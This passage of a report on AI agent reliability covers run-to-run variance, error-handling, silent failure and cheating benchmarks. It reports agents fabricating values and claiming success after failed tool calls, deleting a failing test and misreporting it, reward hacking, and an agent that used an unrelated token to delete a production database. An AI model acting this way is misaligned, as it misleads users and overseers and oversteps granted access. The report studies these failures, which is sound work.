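| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

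The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team could therefore run the same agent twice and mistake the difference for an improvement of two or three points, the size of many published advances. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine full runs of each agent. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, because halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs needed.

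Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. But DeepSWE-preview's solve rate was 11 to 15 percentage points lower at temperature zero, a drop far too large to be chance. An engineer who chose that setting for repeatability would have lost accuracy without making the results more repeatable.

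The team also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed, counting from the end of the shared prompt. The runs usually split within the first few percent of their length, and the median split was within the first 1%. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens in runs of thousands of tokens.

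Runs that diverge this early still end with overall scores only a point or two apart, because gains and losses on individual tasks mostly cancel out. Suppose that 200 of the 500 tasks each had an independent 50% chance of being solved, and the other 300 always had the same result. The number solved among those 200 would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7. That is only 1.4 points on the overall score, even though chance would decide the result on 40% of the tasks. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that an agent will repeat its result on any particular task.

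These are open models that score well below the best current systems. Both harnesses also kept the full conversation to the end of each run. Many commercial harnesses have a model summarise older messages when the context fills up, and Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of summarising for later work. Summarising could plausibly add variation, since every later step would depend on the wording of the summary.

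### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures capture what the average hides. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

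where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent solved a task in 8 of 10 runs, and k = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Only two runs failed, so every pick includes at least one success, and pass@3 is 1. Of the 120 picks, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Cubing the success rate would give 0.8³ = 0.51, but this overestimates pass^3 on average when the rate is estimated from a few runs.

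DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had an average success rate of 34.4%. With five attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks, and all five succeeded on 15.5%, so five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 37% of the tasks. The 52.9% and 15.5% figures fall between two extremes. If every task had been equally hard, with a success rate of 34.4%, they would have been 88% and 0.5%. If the agent had always repeated its result on each task, both would have been 34.4%.

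Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier. Its average was 63.5%, its pass@5 76.2% and its pass^5 49.1%, so about 27% of tasks had mixed results.

Which measure matters depends on what happens to the failures. A programming team with good automated tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so it benefits from variation, as Tandem's customers did. The company with the nightly invoice import has no such test for a misread date, and each night's rows go straight into the accounts. It needs a high pass^k, with k as the number of nights. (How many successful runs it takes to confirm that a repair has worked is a related calculation, which the section on debugging takes up.)

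### Fifteen models and four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at commercial models and a wider range of behaviour. From engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power they took four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs.
- Robustness is whether it still performs when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
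- Predictability is whether its stated confidence gives a usable warning of failure.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks operating rules and how much harm that does.

They keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

The 15 entries cover models released from March 2024 to May 2026. The OpenAI models are GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (at two reasoning settings) and GPT-5.5. The Google models are Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and the Anthropic models are Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. All of them predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may not carry over to those models.

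Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks included GAIA's 165 questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The rest came from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. The team set the temperature to zero for every model that had an adjustable temperature.

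Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency, which compares success and failure across repeated runs, stayed low for all models. Some of the inconsistency may come from the tests themselves, since GAIA uses the live web.

The agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The team compared both the frequency of each type of action and the sequence. If one run reads a file, queries the database and inserts a row, and another queries first, then reads and inserts, the frequencies match perfectly. The sequence measure counts the edits needed to turn one list into the other. Here that is two edits across three positions, so the consistency is only one third.

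Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Weaker models also have more tasks on which they always fail, which counts as consistency and probably explains some of the result.

#### Faults and rewording

The robustness test made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and damaged replies. Most agents lost little accuracy, and scores on τ-bench were close to the maximum. The nominal fault rate was 20%, but according to the published pseudocode, the software that injected a fault then retried the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases, so an agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls. Truncated replies, which an agent might mistake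 for complete ones, would appear in about one call in a thousand. The result supports the claim that agents cope with an occasional visible error, but it is weak evidence about how they handle frequent faults or misleading data.

Agents also coped well when the team renamed fields and changed formats, such as switching dates from year-month-day to the American month-day-year, much as in the invoice file.

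Rewording the user's request caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became, for example, "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Most of the leading models handled this well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. This is probably because the airline tools in τ-bench allow only a few sensible sequences of calls, so a slight misreading has little effect on later steps. On the open web, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different search, which changes all the steps that follow.

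Some of the loss may come from the rewriting, because a paraphrase can drop or add information. For example, one version of the Eiffel Tower question already names Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out.

#### Is reliability just accuracy under another name?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. They accept this for a model that never fails, but argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. Two agents with the same imperfect score can be very different to work with. Engineers can find the tasks that an agent always fails and keep those tasks away from it, but they can't do this if the agent fails on different tasks each time.

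The reply is right about hard tasks, but the objection is stronger for easier jobs, where an agent can succeed almost every time. If an agent has a 90% success rate on every task, it will succeed in all five runs of a task only 59% of the time. At a 99% success rate, it will do so 95% of the time. For a company with one well-defined job, a more capable model may well be the simplest way to get consistent outcomes. The company would still need separate evidence that the model succeeds that often on the company's own files.

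The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that rigidly follows one sequence may adapt badly when something blocks it. The reply is that users can weight each dimension as they like or leave it out. This largely concedes the point, and it means that no single overall score is the correct one. Consistency can also conflict with performance. DeepSWE-preview did much better at temperature 1, which shows that the setting that lets an agent vary can also let it solve more tasks.

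### Intraclass correlation

Researchers in psychology and medicine have long had to separate real differences between people from noise in repeated measurements. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply one of their tools, the intraclass correlation coefficient, to agents:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The between-task variance σ_b² measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and the within-task variance σ_w² measures how much results differ when the agent repeats the same task. An ICC close to 1 means the result depends almost entirely on the task. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are good.

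The team ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77% vs. 64%, both with web search) but had a lower ICC (0.50 vs. 0.74). On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 scored higher on both measures.

| Hardest GAIA questions | Accuracy | σ_b² | σ_w² | ICC | Outcome consistency |
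| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to repeat its result on a given question, although Mustahsan and colleagues read GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it is more consistent as well as more capable. Their published figures imply that within-task variance more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The ICC still rose because GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its results had little of the between-task variance that raises the ICC.

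The last column applies the outcome consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues. For a task with success rate p, (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the within-task variance, so the average across tasks is 1 − 4σ_w². ICC and outcome consistency therefore rank the models in opposite order on the same data. ICC is useful for judging whether a benchmark separates hard tasks from easy ones, but within-task variance or pass^k is a better guide to whether an agent will behave the same way from one day to the next.

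Some of the variance came from outside the models. The team counted any answer that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure. Another language model graded the answers, and nobody had checked how consistently it graded.

### Where repeated runs mostly agree

Other tests have found much less variation. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has 33 tasks in which an agent must use items exactly as it received them and before they expire, such as a digitally signed download link that the server rejects if one character changes. The team ran each task three times per model. Across 25 models, 86.6% of the 733 model-task combinations gave identical results in all three runs.

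Wang and colleagues removed most of the outside sources of variation. They replaced real time with a virtual clock, used fixed seeds to set the content of each task, and ran fixed versions of the models at temperature zero. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks, many of them sensitive to timing. One example of a timing-sensitive task has three links that stay valid for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that starts with the shortest-lived link gets all three files. An agent that leaves that link until last tries it after 16 seconds and fails, although it chose the same actions in a different order. In this task, the variation in order that Rabanser's team observed would determine whether the agent succeeds.

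The 86.6% figure also depends partly on how the team counted agreement. It apparently compares only final results, not the paths to them. Three failures count as agreement, and several of the weaker models scored at or near zero. Three runs also leave few chances to disagree. If each run of a task had a 95% chance of producing the same result, three runs would all agree about 86% of the time, but ten runs would all agree only 60% of the time.

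*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reports similar stability for a larger simulated environment. It tests agents on 258 tasks that involve images and simulated phone apps, with a language model in the role of the user. Across repeated full runs, the standard deviation of the overall score was below 1.3%, close to the 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-Bench-Verified. By the coin-flip arithmetic, the spread could be this small even if about 45 of the 258 tasks were decided purely by chance.

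A controlled environment evidently helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. The agents on SWE-Bench-Verified also worked on fixed copies of the code without other users, and the strongest of them still had mixed results on more than a quarter of the tasks. The kind of task probably matters too. There is one correct way to use a signed link, whereas an agent repairing a bug can look in many places and write many different patches. Agents also vary most on tasks they can solve only some of the time, so the same agent will look less stable on a benchmark with many such tasks than on a benchmark where nearly every task is easy or impossible for it.

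## What an agent does when a step fails

Suppose the invoice agent reads the supplier's file and passes the first row to its insert tool. The tool returns an error message that 04/03/2026 is not a valid date and that the format must be year-month-day. In the old script, an error like this raised an exception, and the handler ended the job. Here, the harness adds the error message to the context and calls the model again, as it would after a successful tool call.

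The model will probably first write down a cause, for example that the supplier has changed its date format. That guess happens to be right, but the harness would also have accepted a wrong one. The model then chooses to convert the dates and try again. The correct conversion depends on whether the day or the month comes first, which the error message doesn't specify.

As in the previous section's example, one run may look only at the other rows and insert 3 April, while another looks up the supplier's earlier invoices and inserts 4 March. Both runs then check their work by comparing the number of rows in the file with the number in the table and the total amounts on both sides, and both match. These checks are sensible, but neither would detect a wrong month. Both runs report that they have imported all the invoices.

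If the supplier allows 30 days for payment, the company will pay on 3 May after the first run and on 3 April after the second. The scheduler receives the same success message in either case, so its branch for unreadable dates never runs, and nobody learns that the supplier has changed its format. The next night the agent guesses again and may pick the other month.

### Seven responses to an error

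Converting the dates was one of several things the agent could have done. The table lists the main ones, starting with the closest to what the company specified.

| Response | In the invoice job | What the caller sees | Is the fault still visible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop and ask | Leaves the file alone and asks which date format the supplier uses | A question or a failure report | Yes |
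| Repeat the call | Sends the same row again | A delay, then success or the same error | Yes if the call fails again, otherwise only in the log |
| Correct the arguments | Rewrites the date as 2026-03-04 or 2026-04-03 | Success | Only if the agent reports the change |
| Use another tool | Downloads the invoices from the supplier's website | Success, with data from another source | Only if the agent names the source |
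| Invent or drop data | Fills in today's date, or skips the row | Success, perhaps with fewer rows | Only to someone who compares the table with the file |
| Change the goal | Moves the file to a "pending" folder and reports it as processed | Success at a different job | Only to someone who looks for the invoices |
| Use access outside the task | Turns off the date check with an administrator's password it found in a settings file | Success | No, and later bad dates will also get through |

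The order of actions in the table is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. Repeating a payment, for example, can do more harm than dropping a row. An action's place in the table also doesn't show whether an engineer planned it. An engineer can program a scheduler to fetch a file from the backup server as a fallback, and an agent can come up with the same fallback by itself. When the agent does so, it is an improvised recovery, meaning a response that the agent devises during the run and no engineer specified, so nobody can look it up beforehand.

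Some errors have a clear correct response. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) say that an agent should normally repeat the call after a temporary error, such as a dropped connection. If the error message names the value to change, the agent should change it, and if the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. They give no single correct response for a fourth group, which includes missing files. Correcting the bad date is less simple than it looks, because the message names the expected format but doesn't supply the month. A correction that the tool accepts may still be wrong.

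Models don't always choose well even in the easy cases. Woo and colleagues tested six small open models. After a temporary error, five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never repeated it.

### Models as error handlers

The idea of letting a language model handle a crash dates from at least 2024, when *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues) proposed a system called Healer. Earlier self-healing software followed rules that engineers had written in advance, such as restarting or returning to a saved state. When a program hits an error it has no handler for, Healer sends the model the source code, the error message, the error's location and the current values of the program's variables. The model writes a short piece of code to repair those values, Healer runs it, and the program continues from the next line. If the repair itself raises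 an error, the program stops and reports the failure in the usual way. Healer doesn't change the source code, so the bug is still there the next time the program runs.

In one example, a tool that collects system logs crashes because the directory it wants to create already exists. The model fixes this by adding "_tmp" to the directory's name and creating that directory instead. The tool then saves the logs, but in a location that nobody had specified.

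Sun and colleagues tested Healer on 1,185 crashes in small programs. With GPT-4, the program continued in 72.8% of cases and gave the correct result in 39.6%. In about 33% of all cases, then, the program kept running but didn't produce the right result. Healer turned these visible crashes into silent failures, unless someone reads a log of its repairs. But ignoring the failed line gave a correct result in only 4.3% of cases, so the model's repairs did much more than keep the programs running.

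*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two researchers with Healer, uses much larger programs. It covers 265 crashes from 18 real software projects. The agents could read the project's files and inspect the paused program before submitting a repair, or give up and let the original error through. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to continue in 38.1% of cases and to pass the relevant test in 28.7%, so about a quarter of the programs it kept running still failed the test.

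A repair that passes its tests may still be harmful. In one case, the image library Pillow stopped with an error because an image file ended too early. An agent can get past this error by switching on a global option that lets Pillow load incomplete images, but the option also makes Pillow skip some later checks on other images. Tan and colleagues built a tool that traces whether values changed by a repair could reach operations the developers want to protect. It flagged 95 of the 545 repairs that passed their tests. Many of these may be false alarms, since the tool also blocked 68% of the safe cases in a controlled trial.

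### Recovery, open failure and silent failure

When a tool fails, an agent may recover, report that it could not finish, or give a wrong answer as if nothing had happened. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, count these outcomes separately. They built RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail at a chosen point in 30 tasks. Each task had another route to the correct answer. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with these faults, and a separate model graded each final answer against the known result.

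Across all agents, 45.6% of the runs ended with the correct answer, 37.1% failed openly and 17.3% failed silently. (Open failures include runs that produced no answer at all.) So when the agents failed, they did so silently about a third of the time. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Failed openly | Failed silently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
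| Tool returns malformed data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. The true rate for partial data may well be higher than the rate in the table, because the fault didn't alter the data in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered.

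Overall success rates don't show how an agent fails. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct answer at similar rates, in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs. But DeepSeek-V4 failed silently, presenting a wrong answer as correct, in 5.5% of runs, and Haiku did so in 19.0%. When Haiku didn't recover, it failed silently about half the time.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents were less likely to make things up after many failed attempts than after few. On persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times failed silently in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. When data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They evidently took the data as valid when it first arrived and built on it.

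Recovery scores also depend heavily on what the test allows. Agents normally couldn't change file permissions in RetryRealistic. When the team let them, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery from the permission fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The test counts recovering this way as a success, but if someone at a company had locked the file on purpose, changing its permissions would breach access rules.

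### Agents notice errors better than wrong data

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice a fault. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a travel booking system and a trading platform. In some runs a tool returned an explicit error, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent.

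The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs in which the tool worked properly. The high rate for explicit errors is consistent with Rabanser's finding that an occasional visible fault reduces agents' accuracy only slightly.

Kraishan's recovery score compares the environment's state at the end of a run with the state the same model reached without a fault, so it does not separate open from silent failure. Wrong values hardly lowered the score. The end states matched in 60.4% of runs with wrong values, against 63.3% of pairs of fault-free runs. But if an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the customer, the database is unchanged and the run counts as recovered.

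Two of the results so far seem to conflict. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, silent failures rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan found that models trained to reason at length detected faults 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. The first study changed how a single model worked, whereas the second compared models that may have been trained differently. Kraishan also counts a fault as detected only if the agent mentions it, so some of the difference may be due to faults that the reasoning models found but did not mention.

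Other benchmarks make recovery impossible in order to test only honesty. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives each model the same record of a failed tool call and scores the report that follows. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. On the 688 main questions, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest, meaning the model either supplied a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for refusing. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported "ok" with the value blacked out.

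Agents also report success after failures that nobody injected. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, the database shows whether the agent did the job. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of AppWorld failures came with a claim of success, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). Rates ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Models acting as judges often missed these cases because they took the confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete.

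#### Can a warning or an instruction help?

A general instruction to be careful seems to do little. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this did not change how often they noticed faults. When Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents never to make up a value, silent failures fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not fall for partial data.

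Sethi and colleagues had much more success with a single sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval had worked before it answered. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the faults they tested were also easier to recognise. A model that checks can easily tell that a blacked-out balance is unusable, whereas half a sales file can look exactly like a complete one. They also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for handling a failed tool.

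Telling the agent that something is wrong also helps. ToolMaze, a benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail* (2026), includes faults that are visible or hidden, and temporary or permanent. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), Woo and colleagues tested four models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with hidden faults. Success rose from 10.9% to 28.1% when the tool's result came with a note that named the problem and the tools available for recovery.

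Woo and colleagues found that repeating a visible error in a new message, with a sentence of advice, improved performance on ToolMaze by 10 to 14 percentage points. The same change made no measurable difference on Kraishan's benchmark.

### Code that hides its own errors

When a model writes a program, it can build the same kind of recovery into the code. Suppose the company asks a coding agent to stop the nightly import from crashing, and the agent adds this handler:

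```
try:
    date = parse_date(row["date"])
except Exception:
    date = today()
```

The script will no longer stop for a bad date. It will give every invoice in the supplier's new format the import date and report success. The handler also catches errors its author never thought of, such as a missing date column. Still, this failure is easier to investigate than an improvised recovery, because the script makes the same substitution every time and an engineer can see why by reading these four lines.

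*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, lists this kind of broad handler alongside default values returned in place of an error, reduced service that the program does not report, and tests that cover only the case where everything works. *AIRA* argues that ordinary code review is poorly suited to finding these patterns, because human programmers make such mistakes less often and in different forms.

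In January 2026, IEEE Spectrum published a small test by Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs. Twiss gave nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude a Python program that failed because it referred to a column missing from its data. No change to the code could supply the missing column, but a model could make the error disappear by using a different one. According to AI Frontier's newsletter summary of the article, *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), GPT-4 handled the problem correctly in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine. GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong solution every time.

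Ten trials are enough to show that GPT-5 did this consistently on that problem, but they only weakly support the newsletter's headline, because one problem is little evidence about coding in general and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent, assigned to convert a set of tests, deleted a test that kept failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. The 2% refers to what agents reported, so it doesn't show how often their code contains handlers like the one above.

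Hidden errors can do more damage when another model reads the output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system in which 67 automatic checks had their code in the wrong field of a settings file. For months, the system ran an empty program for each check and recorded a pass. In another case, an outside service refused a request because the free quota was used up. Each layer of software passed on less of that message, until only a generic error code remained. If a model then has to explain what happened, it must fill in the missing details with little information.

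### How cheating differs from recovery

An agent that deletes a failing test has done something close to cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes cheating as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Researchers often call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring of its work.

An agent recovers from an error by trying to get the job done anyway. It can also cheat when there has been no error, and by cheating it may satisfy the check without doing the job. Recovery and cheating overlap near the bottom of the table of responses, where an agent changes the goal or uses access it was not given. An agent that converts 04/03/2026 to the wrong month has failed to recover but has not cheated, because it was trying to do what the company wanted.

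The most recent comparison of cheating rates is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

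The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Some of the figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
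| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range is wide, so a company's choice of model matters a great deal. But a low score doesn't mean an agent will notice when a tool returns half a file. The studies of silent failure mostly tested older or smaller models, so the two sets of figures mostly describe different agents.

### Could training encourage hidden errors?

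Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the check is whether a program runs and passes its tests, an error handler that hides the failure can score as well as a real repair. A model that honestly reports that the data lacks a column the program needs may score nothing.

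Whether a model gains by hiding a failure depends on the scoring. Suppose a model can't solve a task. It gets 0 points for admitting this. If it hides the error, it gets 1 point if the error passes the check and loses *c* points if the check catches it. If the error passes with probability *p*, hiding it earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 0 whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Without a penalty, hiding the error scores higher on average if it has any chance of passing, but with a penalty of 3 points, the chance must be more than 75%.

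User approval could have a similar effect. The proposed explanation for GPT-5's results in Twiss's test is that newer models learned from whether users accepted the code, and users tend to accept code that runs. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways.

Parts of the argument have better evidence. Training can change how agents respond to errors. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a method that trained agents on injected tool errors and raised their recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. Training can also spread cheating beyond the tasks where it began. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

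Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what agents do when they know that a check decides the outcome, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% also cheated. These agents were responding to their instructions and to examples in the context, so the experiments don't show what training had taught them.

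None of this directly links rewarded checks to hidden errors. Researchers could test for a link by training two otherwise identical models, rewarding only one for admitting failure, and comparing how often each hides an error. The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table do suggest, though, that developers can keep cheating rare in highly capable agents.

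## Recoveries that caused damage

When an agent's recovery goes wrong in a test environment, researchers reset the environment. Agents now also work on live databases and people's own files, where some of their improvised recoveries have destroyed data or interrupted services. News reports tend to group these incidents with other accidents involving agents. This section counts a case as a recovery only if the sources describe both an obstacle the agent faced and damage caused by its response. Few cases meet that test, and most of what is known about them comes from people with an interest in how the events are described.

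### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting provider Railway.

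The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, to delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live customer data on the volume and the backups stored with it.

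Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, though his account doesn't explain how he noticed the loss. PocketOS then restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When he published his account, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says PocketOS has all its data back. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the recovery took two days.

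Later retellings changed some of the facts. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud, but the founder and the provider agree that it was a Railway token. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for an answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again, with gaps in their data.

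The founder and the provider disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway tokens can't be restricted, so every token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane may still be right on a narrower point, because the levels Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token created to change the live system's domains could probably have deleted that system's storage too.

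They also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane believed the only recent ones had been on the deleted volume. But Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters, even for customers who had not set up backups, and these evidently survived.

A script that encountered the same credential mismatch would have reported an error and exited. Its author could have written a fallback that used a second token, but would be unlikely to write one that searched unrelated files for a token and deleted a disk. However, a script with the wrong volume number in a delete command would have done just as much damage. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Only deletions through the website had a 48-hour grace period. Railway extended that period to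 the API after the PocketOS incident.

#### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this answer as the agent "on the record", and many reports repeated it as a confession.

The model generated this text from the conversation so far and from a question that invited an admission of fault. The conversation included the rules and the commands, so the model could correctly match the commands to the rules. But the conversation didn't record why the agent chose deletion unless the agent had written down its reasoning at the time. The "guess" may be an accurate explanation or only a plausible one. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers about the details for this reason. The command that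 Railway received is much better evidence than the model's explanation.

In some cases, the agent's own account is the only evidence of what happened. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent that had been trying to remove a conflicting folder when the whole application directory disappeared. The agent had apparently met an obstacle, but it wrote only that its deletion command "went rogue", which does not explain what happened next.

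### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair software for analysing historical prices of stock options. The agent was to work in a copy of the project and leave the original alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the copy, which the developer called a mirror.

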